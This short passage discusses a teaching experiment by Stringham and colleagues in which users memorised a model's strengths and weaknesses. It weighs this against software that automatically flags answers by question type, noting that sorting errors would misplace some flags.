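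In Stringham and colleagues' teaching experiment, people had to remember a list of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decide which entry fitted each question. They seem to have matched some questions to the wrong entry. Software that sorts each question by type and shows any flag next to the answer would spare users that step, but its sorting mistakes would put some flags on answers that shouldn't have them.
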